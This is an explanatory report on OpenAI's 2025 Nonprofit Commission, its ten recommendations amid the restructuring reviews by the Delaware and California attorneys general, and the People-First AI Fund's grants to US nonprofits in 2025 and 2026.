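# OpenAI's 2025 Nonprofit Commission and the People-First AI Fund

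## Why did OpenAI convene a nonprofit commission, and how did it work?

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, set up the OpenAI Nonprofit Commission in April 2025 as a temporary group of five advisers. A charity oversees OpenAI's business, and the commission had 90 days to advise that charity on its philanthropy. The commission reported in July, and later that month OpenAI announced the People-First AI Fund, a $50 million commitment to US nonprofits that it renewed with another $50 million in 2026. OpenAI set up the commission and the fund while it was trying to change its legal structure. The attorneys general of two states could have challenged that change, and critics said from the first weeks that the commission was meant to help OpenAI avoid a challenge.

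### A company under a charity's control

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. Its founders thought artificial general intelligence (AGI) might arrive, and they wanted to work on it "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Its Delaware certificate of incorporation irrevocably dedicated the organization's property to its charitable purposes.

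The research turned out to need far more computing power than donors would pay for. In *Why OpenAI's structure must evolve to advance our mission* (December 27, 2024), OpenAI wrote that it had received $137 million in early cash donations and had estimated in 2019 that building AGI would cost around $10 billion. So it created a for-profit arm that year. Investors and employees could earn profits up to a cap, anything above that would go to the nonprofit, and the nonprofit's board kept control of the whole enterprise.

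The board used that control in November 2023, when it dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive. Four days later, Aspan (2023) in *Fortune* called the dismissal "a rare reversal of the usual power dynamics" between purpose and profit. Nearly all of OpenAI's employees backed Altman, Microsoft helped, and he returned within days. But investors had seen a charity's board remove the head of a company they had funded, and they reportedly began to demand an end to the arrangement, according to Obsolete's *Inside OpenAI's Controversial Plan to Abandon its Nonprofit Roots*, a newsletter investigation from April 2025.

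OpenAI's plan of December 2024 would have given them that. The for-profit arm would become a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose as well as shareholders' interests. This corporation would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business", while the nonprofit would hold shares in it and hire staff for charitable work in fields such as health care, education and science. OpenAI was also in a hurry. Obsolete cited a *Wall Street Journal* report that the company would have to return $20 billion of a $40 billion funding round if it had not converted by the end of 2025.

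OpenAI's ability to convert depended heavily on two attorneys general. A charity has no owners who can sue its directors for giving up its assets for too little, so state attorneys general in the United States act on the public's behalf. Delaware's attorney general represents the people a charity exists to serve. For OpenAI, those people are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Attorney General Kathy Jennings opened a review on October 9, 2024, based on news reports. In a letter covered by Axios' *OpenAI's for-profit plan questioned by Delaware Attorney General* (2024), she told the company that her office should see the terms before any deal closed.

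Attorney General Rob Bonta of California, where OpenAI has its headquarters, supervises charitable assets and can go to court to protect them. EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of Californian foundations and nonprofits, formally asked him to do so on January 29, 2025, in the San Francisco Foundation's *Coalition Requests Attorney General Action to Protect OpenAI's Charitable Assets* (2025). Neither attorney general had to decide by a set date. "You can't hurry the attorneys general," Rose Chan Loui, who directs a center on nonprofits at UCLA's law school, told Obsolete.

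### The five advisers and their brief

Two months after the coalition's request, on April 2, 2025, OpenAI announced that its board had told the company to convene "a select group of experts". They were to help its philanthropy understand the most urgent and intractable problems that nonprofits face. They would also gather opinions from people who work in fields such as health and education, above all in California, and hand in their views within 90 days. The board undertook to "consider" what they wrote. On April 15 OpenAI named four advisers and a convener:

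- Dolores Huerta, who had just turned 95, co-founded the United Farm Workers union with Cesar Chavez in 1962. She later started a foundation that trains community organizers in California.
- Monica Lozano had been publisher and editor of *La Opinión*, the largest Spanish-language newspaper in the country, and president of College Futures Foundation, which works to get low-income Californians into college. She also sat on Apple's board.
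- Robert K. Ross, a doctor by training, had led The California Endowment, a statewide health foundation, for more than two decades.
- Jack Oliver, a lawyer, investor and longtime Republican fundraiser, had co-chaired the ONE Campaign, the singer Bono's organization against poverty and disease.
- Daniel Zingale, the convener, had advised governors of both parties, run California's Department of Managed Health Care and served as a senior vice president of The California Endowment.

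Obsolete observed that the advisers had "no clear experience in AI governance" but deep connections to California. That was less odd given their job, which was to guide a public consultation, collect the best ideas for OpenAI's giving and submit findings, keeping in mind "both the promise and risks of AI". The brief did not cover how OpenAI tests its models or decides whether to release them. The group also had no power over the restructuring. *OpenAI picks labor icon Dolores Huerta and other philanthropy advisers*, an Associated Press story carried by AM 590 The Answer, noted at the time that the group's advice would not bind OpenAI.

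Ross and Zingale had a connection that bore directly on the legal dispute. On April 9, between OpenAI's two announcements, the coalition had filed a much longer request with Bonta, the San Francisco Foundation's *Petition for Attorney General Action to Protect the Charitable Nature* (2025). More than fifty organizations signed it, according to the San Francisco Foundation's *Calling on California Attorney General to protect OpenAI charitable assets*. The petitioners wanted Bonta to halt the restructuring, establish what the nonprofit's assets were worth and move them to independent charities. Their model was the conversion of California's nonprofit health insurers into for-profit companies in the 1990s, when regulators made sure the charitable assets went to new, separately governed foundations.

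One of those foundations was The California Endowment, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026). Two of OpenAI's five advisers had therefore spent years at an institution created through the remedy OpenAI's critics were asking for. OpenAI's lawyers later told Bonta that the comparison "misses the mark" because the nonprofit itself was not converting.

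### Three months of consultation

The commission first sent a written request for input to a broad list of nonprofits. It then held seven listening sessions around California, including in the Central Valley, the Inland Empire east of Los Angeles and the rural north. The members and their small staff also talked privately with acquaintances and colleagues. They left these people's names off the published list of participants but offered to supply them on request.

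The Commission to Advise OpenAI's Nonprofit (2025) signed its cover letter on July 16. According to the letter, the commission heard from more than 500 individuals and 100 organizations, and the organizations "represent over 7 million Americans". The commission did not consult those 7 million people, so the 500 is the better measure of how many people it heard from. A single submission from an umbrella body such as the California Labor Federation, which is on the list, could add a very large membership to the 7 million. The commission did not explain how it reached that figure or whether it had allowed for people who belong to several of the groups.

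Most of the organizations on the list are Californian union locals, food banks, community colleges, congregations and community foundations. The list also includes LatinoProsperity and the San Francisco Foundation, which led the campaign against the restructuring, and a few groups that work on the dangers of advanced AI, such as the Alignment Research Center and the AI Futures Project. The advisers had founded or run several of the listed organizations, among them the United Farm Workers, the Dolores Huerta Foundation, College Futures Foundation and The California Endowment. The consultation therefore reached OpenAI's opponents but relied on the advisers' own networks, as they admitted when they wrote that they had begun "where our roots run deepest". They also acknowledged that some communities had been skeptical of the process itself.

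The commission reported having "unfettered access" to OpenAI's most senior AI researchers. But Zingale told the Associated Press that the members decided early on to have no contact with Altman, to protect their independence, though they did quote him in the report. This shielded them from the person with the most obvious interest in their conclusions, but it also meant they never questioned him about the restructuring he was leading.

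OpenAI released the report on July 17, 2025, with a short statement. In the statement, OpenAI's board thanked the "independent" commission and called the contributions of the people it had consulted "valuable input", but did not commit to any of the recommendations.

### Was it meant to win over California?

The commission drew suspicion as soon as its members were named. Goldman (2025) noted in *OpenAI taps high-profile advisors for its nonprofit*, a *Fortune* newsletter, that OpenAI had presented its advisers about a week after the petition to Bonta, whose approval the company needed. Orson Aguilar, the head of LatinoProsperity and a leader of EyesOnOpenAI, told Obsolete that the commission was "a calculated PR stunt to distract us from the real issue", which he saw as the transfer of nonprofit assets into private hands. A former OpenAI employee, unnamed in the newsletter, said the effort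 felt "like a bribe to California".

The dates support only part of this. OpenAI announced the commission on April 2, a week before the petition, so the petition cannot have prompted it. But the coalition had been publicly pressing Bonta since January, and Aguilar made the broader claim that the commission was "a reaction to the work of our campaign and others".

OpenAI's own lawyers lent that some support. On May 15 they sent Bonta a 13-page *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action to Protect the Charitable Nature* (2025). They wrote that OpenAI had increased its contact with nonprofits and created the commission to further its mission, "especially in the face of such detractors". The detractor they named was Elon Musk, a co-founder who was suing OpenAI and ran a competing AI company; they did not mean the coalition. They also described each of the five members' Californian credentials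 and assured Bonta that the commission would help OpenAI benefit "the citizens of California and beyond". They added that it had invited every petitioner to contribute.

This letter is the best evidence for the critics' charge. It shows that by mid-May, whatever its intentions in early April, OpenAI was citing the commission in its defense to the official reviewing its plans. The letter is not evidence that the advisers shared this aim, and their conduct suggests that they did not see themselves as advocates for the company. They took submissions from its critics and went beyond philanthropy to ask for lasting oversight by the attorneys general and a fair valuation of the nonprofit's assets, requests the coalition would have recognized as similar to its own. In January 2026, Ross told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that inside OpenAI "you can see there's this epic struggle between mission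 and profit". He also called the subpoenas that OpenAI had sent to nonprofit critics "distressing".

The commission's independence was limited. OpenAI chose its five members, wrote its brief and set its deadline, and OpenAI's board was free to ignore its report. The commission disbanded after reporting, so it had no standing to check what OpenAI did next. It is unclear whether the members were paid, since there is no mention of pay in OpenAI's announcement of their appointment or in their report.

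The commission's July report called for a nonprofit to keep control of OpenAI, and the Associated Press led its story with that demand. OpenAI had already promised this on May 5, 2025, when it dropped the part of its December plan that would have ended the nonprofit's control. The commission's members had been in place for 20 days, and Altman told staff in a letter that day that he looked forward to their recommendations. Board chair Bret Taylor wrote that the decision followed conversations with civic leaders and with the offices of both attorneys general. Neither man named the civic leaders, so they may have included a commissioner, but nothing in either text suggests it. The Delaware Department of Justice later attributed the reversal to "engagement and prompting" by Jennings and Bonta.

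The May promise left much unsettled. Fred Blackwell, the chief executive of the San Francisco Foundation, objected that it did not address "the independence from profit-seeking of the OpenAI nonprofit", in a statement collected in the foundation's *News Round-Up*. An Associated Press report in Fortune (2025) quoted Bonta's office as saying the matter was "ongoing". EyesOnOpenAI met Bonta in May and sent him another letter in June, according to Nonprofit Quarterly. OpenAI had still not said how much of the new corporation the nonprofit would own when the commission reported in July, and the two attorneys general did not finish their reviews until October.

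## What did the commission recommend?

In its July 2025 report, *Toward a People-First Future in the Age of Intelligence*, the Commission to Advise OpenAI's Nonprofit (2025) asked the nonprofit to fund community organizations, help the public understand AI and give ordinary people a say in how it works. It also asked for the nonprofit to be independent of the business it oversees. The report is 31 pages long before the appendices and gives no dollar figures. Much of it is written in an elevated style, with many references to dignity and "civic architecture". Only some of the proposals are specific enough for an outsider to check later whether OpenAI carried them out.

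The commission had three aims: closing economic gaps, treating AI literacy as a civic skill, and making philanthropy accountable to the public. To close economic gaps, it wanted money to go to workers, caregivers and communities likely to suffer most from AI. Its examples included retraining cooperatives, AI apprenticeships run through unions, and software that warns tenants at risk of eviction and helps them find legal aid.

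The commissioners said that a democracy needs AI literacy, the ability to understand and question AI, to protect itself, just as it needs voting and free speech. They suggested paying artists, teachers and faith leaders to explain AI in accessible language, and using schools and libraries to teach people about it.

The commission based its aim for philanthropy on complaints it had heard that conventional giving had sometimes become a way for funders to manage their reputations, while grantees had to "perform worthiness" to get money. It wanted regional hubs of community foundations and local groups to help set funding priorities. It also wanted the nonprofit to hire people from the communities it serves and give young people a real role in deciding how it uses its resources.

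### The ten recommendations

The commission drew up ten priorities for the nonprofit's spending and made ten formal recommendations to OpenAI's board. The recommendations fall into three groups.

| Group | Recommendation | Could an outsider check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Mission | 1. Adopt a binding charter of mission and values | Yes |
| Mission | 2. Invest in line with the mission and value the nonprofit's assets fairly | Partly, if OpenAI published the valuation |
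| Mission | 3. Keep the nonprofit independent, funded and legally accountable | Partly, since the commission set no minimum standard |
| Community spending | 4. Fund local organizing, education, health care, housing and public services | Hardly, since almost any grant in these fields would count |
| Community spending | 5. Launch an emergency fund | Yes, though the commission left its size open |
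| Community spending | 6. Help people understand and question AI | Hardly, for the same reason as number 4 |
| Community spending | 7. Change how the nonprofit gives money and employs staff | Yes, for its rules on leadership and term limits |
| Working methods | 8. Offer stabilizing grants, innovation labs and open calls for ideas | Partly, since labs and open calls would be visible |
| Working methods | 9. Keep money and staff ready for sudden events, such as a disinformation campaign | Partly, if OpenAI published the budget |
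| Working methods | 10. Collect feedback from communities and record what changes as a result | Yes, if the records were public |

Recommendation 1 is easy to check but would not necessarily change much. The charter was to cover everything from grants and hiring to platform design. The commissioners offered their own opening chapter as a framework, but that chapter is a statement of ideals with no enforceable duties. OpenAI could have adopted a similar charter and taken on very few obligations.

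Recommendation 7 has more definite rules for staffing. Everyone who can award grants would have to leave the post after a fixed period, which would keep them from becoming entrenched and open jobs to people from community groups. The commission did not say how long that period should be. Staff would also spend part of their time working in fields such as community organizing or direct services.

The commission also wanted a written rule that a human must lead the nonprofit, arguing that "non-sentient agents" cannot hold the moral authority the job requires. Zingale told the Associated Press, in a story carried by Newsday, that the recommendation was serious and "a sign of the times". The rule would have been easy for OpenAI to adopt, since a sentence in the bylaws would probably have been enough.

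The commissioners suggested that the nonprofit publish its criteria for choosing grantees and create online dashboards showing grants, their results and where the money went. Each year, it would also tell the public what it had learned, including its mistakes. People who gave advice should be able to find out how it had affected a decision, or why it had not.

Some of the commission's more unusual ideas were not in its list of recommendations. One was to try an "AI dividend" in a tribal or rural region where automation had displaced workers. The term generally means paying people a share of the wealth that AI produces, but the commission did not define it or say how large the payments should be, who would receive them or how long a trial should last. At the listening session in California's rural north, a participant had asked whether people could receive some of the money made from mining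 their data. Another idea, in the cover letter, was a "Philanthropy Corps" of OpenAI researchers and others who would help organizations use AI.

### Who should control OpenAI?

The commission was most forceful about governance. It called AI "too consequential" for the private sector, or any single sector, to govern alone. Zingale told the Associated Press that government shouldn't govern it alone either, and that a nonprofit could provide a "common sector" in which the public takes part. The commissioners believed that answering to the attorneys general of California and Delaware gave OpenAI an advantage over other major AI companies, and they wanted this oversight to continue after the restructuring.

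They made several requests to support the nonprofit's independence:

- Its directors should put the public mission first in every decision.
- The business should guarantee it enough money to continue its work "in perpetuity".
- It should have stronger conflict-of-interest rules.
- It should publish regular reports, with evidence, on its progress toward the mission.
- OpenAI should value the nonprofit's assets fairly, especially where their value came from the public's data, labor and culture.

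The valuation mattered because so much money was at stake. According to an Associated Press story in Newsday, the nonprofit had reported $23 million in assets for 2023, while the for-profit company's valuation had reached $300 billion. The commission did not say who should carry out the valuation or how.

The commission was just as vague about power. It did not say who should appoint or remove the company's directors, how many people could sit on both boards, or what share of the company the nonprofit should own. These gaps weakened its other requests, because a director who sits on both boards can still promise to put the mission first, and the business could meet a funding guarantee with an annual allowance instead of a large block of shares. OpenAI could have accepted all the commission's advice on governance and still had nearly the same people running both organizations. In January 2026,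 The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported that the foundation shared all but one of its board members with the company.

The attorneys general later negotiated the details that the commission had left out. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that criticized the restructuring, counted 20 concessions that the attorneys general obtained. The nonprofit alone would appoint the company's directors, and it could remove them. A second director would have to serve only on the nonprofit's board, and a safety committee could stop the release of a model.

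The commission said nothing about enforceable powers, more likely because OpenAI had asked for advice on its philanthropy than because the commissioners were unaware of the issue. Ekō's campaign page, *Tell the OpenAI Commission*, suggested points for supporters to raise with the commissioners, including that OpenAI had still not explained how its board would get "legally enforceable powers" over daily operations. The commission lists Ekō as a participant.

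Elsewhere, the commissioners went beyond philanthropy and set out principles for any social media platform or creator tools that OpenAI might build. Such products should limit disinformation and manipulation, be open about how they select and promote content, and protect users' right to dissent.

### How much did it say about safety?

Safety was the seventh of the ten spending priorities. The commission wrote that AI systems "pose profound risks to individuals, institutions, and democracy itself". It asked the nonprofit to fund independent safety research and support adversarial testing, in which people deliberately try to make a system fail or cause harm. It also wanted more openness about how developers evaluate and release AI tools, and it warned against "commercial pressure to under-respond to harm". For example, it suggested that civil society groups could run their own testing centers,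 or that technology ethicists, unions and human rights groups could help test AI systems.

This proposal was useful because the nonprofit's directors would not have to rely entirely on the company's account of its models if the nonprofit paid for its own tests. But outside testers can find dangers before a release only if the company lets them use the unreleased model, and the commission did not ask for such access. It also did not say what the nonprofit should do if the tests went badly, and it never mentioned a power to delay or stop a model.

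The entry on safety is about 120 words long, roughly the same as the entry on the arts. But five of the ten priorities concern civic life and culture: local organizing, storytelling and media, the arts, AI literacy, and building trust with communities. The suggested recipients included local museums, art cooperatives, digital studios and groups of online influencers. Zingale told the Associated Press that the commission had specifically recommended funding theater, art and health because the nonprofit should spend some of its money on "human to human activities".

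The imbalance is clearer in the formal recommendations. None of the ten is about safety, and the word does not appear in the text that explains them. Recommendation 4 is for the nonprofit to invest according to the spending priorities. It lists several of them, from local organizing to public literacy, but not safety. The list may be shorthand, since it also omits the arts and the environment, but artists and climate work appear in other recommendations. The closest reference to safety is a suggestion that the emergency fund could respond to "emerging harms".

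The commissioners worried mostly about AI's effects on jobs, inequality and public trust. They wrote that the risk "goes beyond misalignment" (AI systems pursuing goals people did not intend), and they were more concerned that AI would amplify existing social problems. The quotation they placed after the safety priority is about companies taking people's stories without permission and automated decisions displacing them. Although the Alignment Research Center and the AI Futures Project took part in the consultation, the commission quoted neither by name.

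The commission also left out a safety promise in OpenAI's charter, though it cited the charter repeatedly on sharing benefits and preventing concentrations of power. OpenAI promises there to stop competing with, and start helping, a safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does. Not For Private Gain describes this promise as part of what separates OpenAI's mission from that of an ordinary AI company.

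### The emergency fund

In Recommendation 5, the commission asked the nonprofit to set up an emergency fund for the "civic ecosystem", its term for the organizations and networks that serve and organize communities. The commissioners wrote that philanthropic support had collapsed or disappeared over the previous year in areas including youth organizing, local media, housing and partnerships with labor. They wanted the fund to keep threatened groups operating.

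They suggested four broad uses for the money:

- local organizations that connect communities and have their trust
- groups that build social movements and had lost support from other funders
- quick responses to new harms, gaps in services or disinformation
- community health, climate work and important scientific research

The nonprofit would govern the fund but design it with community partners. The commissioners wanted the fund to start soon and pay grants quickly, without the slow grant cycles, opaque reviews and fear of risk that they saw at other funders. But designing a fund with many partners takes time, which could delay the start. The commission did not say who the partners should be, how much authority they would have or how soon the first grants should go out.

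The commissioners called the fund a "critical stopgap" and wrote that it was no substitute for the structural changes they wanted. OpenAI could therefore satisfy recommendation 5 with a fund and still leave the requests about governance, valuation and accountability unanswered.

The commission did not set the fund's size either, asking only for a "substantial" commitment. OpenAI chose the $50 million figure, though the Chronicle of Philanthropy later wrote that the commission had recommended "the $50 million community fund". The company announced the money on July 18, the day after it released the report, in *A $50 million fund to build with communities*, and said it was "answering the call from the Commission". In the announcement, OpenAI emphasized AI more than the commission had, and wanted partners to use it in areas such as education and health care. The commission had wanted to help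 struggling organizations survive, whether or not they used AI.

### The report card and the board's reply

The commission proposed that someone independent should publish a "report card" on OpenAI and its competitors after a year. It suggested five tests:

- Had the nonprofit adopted its mission and values charter and put it into practice?
- Had money reached community organizations and projects that give people more control over their lives?
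- Did communities have a role in governance that made a real difference?
- Had the nonprofit changed its grantmaking to share influence, support new ideas and keep humans in charge?
- Had other AI companies acted with similar integrity, particularly in response to effects on people such as job losses?

The first test has a fairly clear answer, at least on whether a charter exists. The others depend on judgment, because the commission did not define how much money, influence or integrity would be enough. None of the tests covers safety research, the valuation of the nonprofit's assets or the independence of its board, although the commission had raised all three earlier. The commission also did not say who should write the report card or pay for it.

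Critics of the restructuring published an *OpenAI Report Card* in the fall of 2026. They graded the company on its legal duties and its agreement with California's attorney general, not on the commission's five tests.

OpenAI's board replied on July 17 in only about 160 words. The directors offered their thanks and said they were committed to a nonprofit that was "well-resourced, mission-led, and responsive" to communities. They did not discuss any of the ten recommendations individually or mention the report card, the attorneys general or safety.

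## How did the People-First AI Fund work, and who received the money?

OpenAI's nonprofit awarded $100 million through the People-First AI Fund between December 2025 and October 2026. About 90% went to charities, most of them small or medium-sized, that had applied through two open calls. The nonprofit's board chose the recipients of the other $9.5 million.

| | 2025 open call | Board's own choices | 2026 open call |
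|---|---|---|---|
| Announced | December 3, 2025 | Probably June 2026 | October 1, 2026 |
| Total | $40.5 million | $9.5 million | $50 million |
| Recipients | 208 | 6 named | 163 |
| Mean grant | About $195,000 | About $1.6 million | About $307,000 |

### The 2025 open call

OpenAI announced the fund on July 18, 2025, without publishing rules or dates. That same week it had held a "Nonprofit Jam", where 1,000 nonprofit leaders in ten places around the country tried building things with AI. On August 28, OpenAI's *Supporting nonprofit and community innovation* (2025) set an application period of September 8 to October 8. The company promised to pay unrestricted grants, which recipients may spend on any part of their work, by the end of the year.

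The full rules came out on the day applications opened, in OpenAI's *A People-First AI Fund* (2025). The company wanted to support work in three areas:

- **AI literacy and public understanding**, for example training teachers, faith leaders and artists to talk about AI with people who trust them
- **Community innovation**, where residents help decide how a local school, library or clinic uses AI
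- **Economic opportunity**, including job preparation, tools for caregivers and local businesses, and cooperatives

The literacy theme came almost directly from the commission's report.

Applicants had to be public charities with 501(c)(3) status, the tax category for most American charities, and work mainly in the United States. They did not need experience with AI. Their annual budgets had to be under $10 million, and OpenAI said it would "primarily" consider applicants with budgets above $500,000. It announced no maximum grant size. It ruled out organizations that planned to pass the money on to others, and projects without their own legal status that operate under another charity's. Two days later, after many inquiries, it also ruled out centers and departments inside larger institutions.

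The application form had only four short questions. OpenAI reported nearly 3,000 applicants, so about 7% were successful. Adam Hertzman, a consultant who had been urging his clients to apply, was surprised that more nonprofits hadn't applied. He told the Associated Press that few small and medium-sized nonprofits seemed to have heard of the call for applications (The Chronicle of Philanthropy, *OpenAI Awards $40.5 Million to a Wide Range of Nonprofits*, 2025).

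### Who chose the 208 grantees?

Daniel Zingale, the commission's convener, helped the nonprofit turn the commission's advice into a working program. His team then reviewed applications to the fund with outside grantmaking experts, advisers and members of the commission. According to OpenAI, people rather than software reviewed every application. The board of the nonprofit, by then called the OpenAI Foundation, made the final decisions.

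OpenAI did not say which commissioners took part. This matters because one of the 208 grantees is the Dolores Huerta Foundation, which commissioner Dolores Huerta founded. No public evidence suggests that Huerta was involved in the decision to fund it, and the foundation, a well-known Californian organizing group, was a plausible candidate anyway. But OpenAI also did not say whether reviewers had to step aside when they had ties to an applicant. It could easily have addressed this in a sentence, and the commission itself had asked for stronger conflict-of-interest rules at the nonprofit.

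Of the 208 grantees, 71 (about 34%) work only in California, which has around 12% of the country's population. OpenAI acknowledged this concentration and attributed it to its commitment to its home state. It did not say how many applicants were Californian, so it is unclear whether they had better odds than others or simply applied in larger numbers. The commission had held all of its listening sessions in the state, which may have made the fund better known there.

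In a post on a forum for people interested in effective charity, *The OpenAI Foundation has announced its first round of grants*, Larks (2025) thought the main criterion had been to reach as many politicians' constituencies as possible. Erich Grunewald replied that it was the most "PR-optimized" list of donations he had ever seen, though he added that many of the charities do some good. Both were giving impressions based on a list of names. A third of the grantees were in California, which an even spread across constituencies would not have produced. That share fits better with a suspicion that OpenAI wanted goodwill where an attorney general was reviewing its restructuring. But both attorneys general finished their reviews in October and the awards came in December, so only the promise of money could have helped OpenAI with them.

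Few of the grantees specialize in technology. The recipients include a public library in Pennsylvania, a health center serving remote parts of Alaska, a group that takes combat veterans into the Montana wilderness, and several dance companies. OpenAI said many recipients had never used AI or were only starting to explore it.

OpenAI's list gives no amounts, but two grantees disclosed theirs. The Three Rivers Young People's Orchestras in Pittsburgh received $90,000, a tenth of its annual budget. Its director, Lindsey Nova, said she was shocked to be chosen. The orchestra already used ChatGPT for drafting and said so in its application. It proposed to look into an app that would record rehearsals and match the conductor's comments to the right moment in the recording, so young players would know what to practice.

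PICO California, a network that organizes religious congregations, received $450,000. It belongs to EyesOnOpenAI, the coalition that had fought the restructuring. Its director, Joseph Tomás McKellar, told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that the application was fairly light and that the grant put no limits on advocacy beyond the ordinary rules for charities.

### The remaining $9.5 million

OpenAI had set aside $9.5 million for organizations that already used AI in fields such as health. In December 2025 it said it would name them in the coming months. OpenAI Foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund*, which named them, is undated, but Inside Philanthropy's *12 People to Know at the OpenAI Foundation* (2026) placed the grants in June 2026. The update also said new applications would open on June 15, so it probably appeared in the first half of that month, almost a year after OpenAI first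 promised the money.

Five of the six recipients work in health:

- Every Cure looks for new uses for existing medicines. Its AI system scores about 3,000 approved drugs against about 18,500 diseases, and it wants to double the number of promising matches it can evaluate.
- Dollar For helps patients apply to have hospital bills forgiven. It had cleared over $150 million in medical debt before the grant and hopes to reach $1 billion with AI.
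- CareMessage sends health information and reminders by text message to low-income patients.
- OCHIN, which supports clinics in 42 states, is starting a program to help them adopt AI.
- The Manton Center at Boston Children's Hospital is building a tool that helps doctors reanalyze the genetic data of patients with undiagnosed rare diseases.

The sixth, the Lenfest Institute for Journalism, will work with Axios Media and others to train local reporters to use AI. The OpenAI Foundation did not publish individual grant amounts. If the six shared the whole $9.5 million, their mean grant was about eight times the mean grant in the open call.

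These grants had little to do with the idea of a fund for struggling local groups. The Manton Center could not have applied to the open call because it is part of a hospital. But these grants' goals are much easier to measure. Someone could check in a few years whether Dollar For had cleared $1 billion in debt, while it is hard to name a comparable test for a youth orchestra.

### What changed in 2026

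The Foundation took applications for another $50 million from June 15 to July 15, 2026. It replaced the three earlier themes with community support services, community arts and culture, and community journalism and media (OpenAI Foundation, *Committing to communities*, 2026). Within support services, it prioritized groups that help people deal with complicated systems such as legal aid, public benefits and disability services.

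The emphasis on arts and media matched the commission's spending priorities. Economic opportunity was no longer a theme, even though closing economic gaps had been one of the commission's three aims. The Foundation may have meant to cover this through a separate $250 million program on AI and the economy, which it had announced in the spring.

It also changed who could apply. The minimum budget of $500,000 became a firm requirement, and the Foundation expected to favor groups with budgets between $1 million and $8 million. Some community foundations and other organizations that pass money on to other groups could now apply, but on separate terms, and they could not receive unrestricted grants. Applicants did not have to use a particular AI product, and their choice of product would not affect decisions. This rule kept the fund from being a direct sales channel for ChatGPT, though OpenAI still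 stands to gain if more charities get used to working with AI.

On October 1, the OpenAI Foundation named 163 grantees in 35 states and Washington, D.C., in *Supporting Communities* (2026). Most had not received money in 2025. The Foundation gave more money to fewer groups than in the 2025 open call, so the mean grant rose by more than half.

Most of their plans are modest. JustFix, in New York, is exploring tools to help tenants understand their rent records and deal with eviction, which is similar to an example the commission gave. Greater Bakersfield Legal Assistance, in California's Central Valley, is testing AI for taking in new cases and producing material in several languages. The Nashville Jazz Workshop wants to make its concert archive searchable and try out an AI companion that introduces newcomers to jazz. A large share of the other applicants wanted help with paperwork, fundraising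 and administration to give small staffs more time for people.

### What is known about results

The clearest outcome figures are for the Rural Opportunity Institute in North Carolina, which received grants in both years. It helps rural schools claim public money for students' mental health care. The OpenAI Foundation reported that the institute, using AI for back-office work, had helped its partner schools double their Medicaid revenue and triple the number of students getting mental health services. The Foundation did not give starting numbers or dates, and it did not credit its own grant with the improvement.

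There appears to be no published evaluation of the fund as of early December 2026. None of the ten latest headlines on the OpenAI Foundation's news page announces one. The Foundation has referred to lessons from the 2025 round when explaining its new rules. *AI for Civil Society and Philanthropy*, which introduced a later Foundation program, says the Foundation saw "firsthand" through the fund how trusted organizations use AI. Readers cannot check the lessons without knowing what grantees reported.

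It is also early to judge the grants' effects, because the 2025 grantees have had their money for about a year and the 2026 grantees for two months at most. Unrestricted grants are hard to evaluate in any case, because a charity may spend the money on rent or salaries and improve its work in ways that no one can trace to a particular donor.

### Was this the emergency fund the commission wanted?

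The commission had wanted its emergency fund to pay quickly and keep threatened groups operating. OpenAI moved fast for a funder with nearly 3,000 proposals to review, announcing the 208 grants less than five months after launching the fund and eight weeks after applications closed. The short application form and unrestricted grants also addressed the commission's complaints about other funders.

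The purpose was different, however. OpenAI asked applicants how their work fitted its themes on AI, and its published criteria gave no priority to groups that had lost funding or were about to close. A struggling food bank could apply and spend a grant on staying open, but it had to present itself as having something to do with AI. The Foundation made this more explicit in 2026, when it asked for "genuine interest" in learning about or experimenting with the technology.

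Some of the groups the commission had in mind could not apply. New movements often start as projects under another charity's legal status, and OpenAI excluded such projects in both years. Very small groups had little chance in 2025 and none in 2026 unless a larger grantee passed money on to them. The commission had also wanted community foundations to help set priorities as regional hubs. In 2025 OpenAI would not fund them to make their own grants, and in 2026 it let some do so, but only within themes it had already chosen.

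The commission had wanted community partners to help design the fund. OpenAI credited the commission's listening sessions, the Nonprofit Jam, and conversations with groups including the American Federation of Teachers and a program for older adults at AARP. It also thanked unnamed community leaders for helping to shape the fund. The language of the 2025 themes suggests that OpenAI listened to some of what these people said. But the Jam took place in the same week that OpenAI announced the fund, too late to have had much influence on the decision to create it or on its size. OpenAI has not described any community group as having a vote on the rules or the grants. The closest thing to outside participants in the decisions were the commission members who helped with the review, and OpenAI had chosen them.

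### A small sum beside $167 billion

The $40.5 million was OpenAI's largest outside gift up to that point, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI’s Foundation to Donate $40.5 Million to US Nonprofits* (2025). The nonprofit had given away $7.5 million in 2024. But it had also become the richest US charity by assets, ahead of Harvard University and the Gates Foundation, according to *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology site IT之家 that drew on a tax filing The New York Times had obtained.

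The Foundation's interests in OpenAI were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) broke this down into $140.2 billion in shares and $26.8 billion in rights to more shares. The Foundation's grants for the year came to about $41 million, or about $1 for every $4,000 it held in OpenAI. Nearly all of the grant money came from the fund.

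Don Howard, who runs the James Irvine Foundation in California, called the 2025 grants "an embarrassingly small amount of money" in an interview with The Chronicle of Philanthropy. Most large American foundations must pay out 5% of their assets each year, which would be more than $8 billion on assets of $167 billion. The OpenAI Foundation is exempt because, despite its name, it is legally a public charity rather than a private foundation.

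The comparison is somewhat unfair to the Foundation. It received its stake only in late October 2025, so it had about two months to give any of it away that year. Almost all of its new wealth is also in OpenAI shares, which are not publicly traded, and it could not have sold billions of dollars' worth at short notice. According to Inside Philanthropy, OpenAI filed confidentially in June 2026 to go public, which could eventually make the shares easier to sell.

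But a lack of cash only partly explains why the fund was limited to $50 million, since the Foundation could find far more when it chose to. On March 24, 2026, less than four months after the first awards, it pledged $1 billion in grants over the following year and said it would build up its capacity as a funder (Beaty, 2026, *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants*). By December it had approved that much and paid out hundreds of millions, according to IT之家. This is a real answer to Howard's complaint, but it also means that the community fund is now only about a twentieth of the Foundation's giving.

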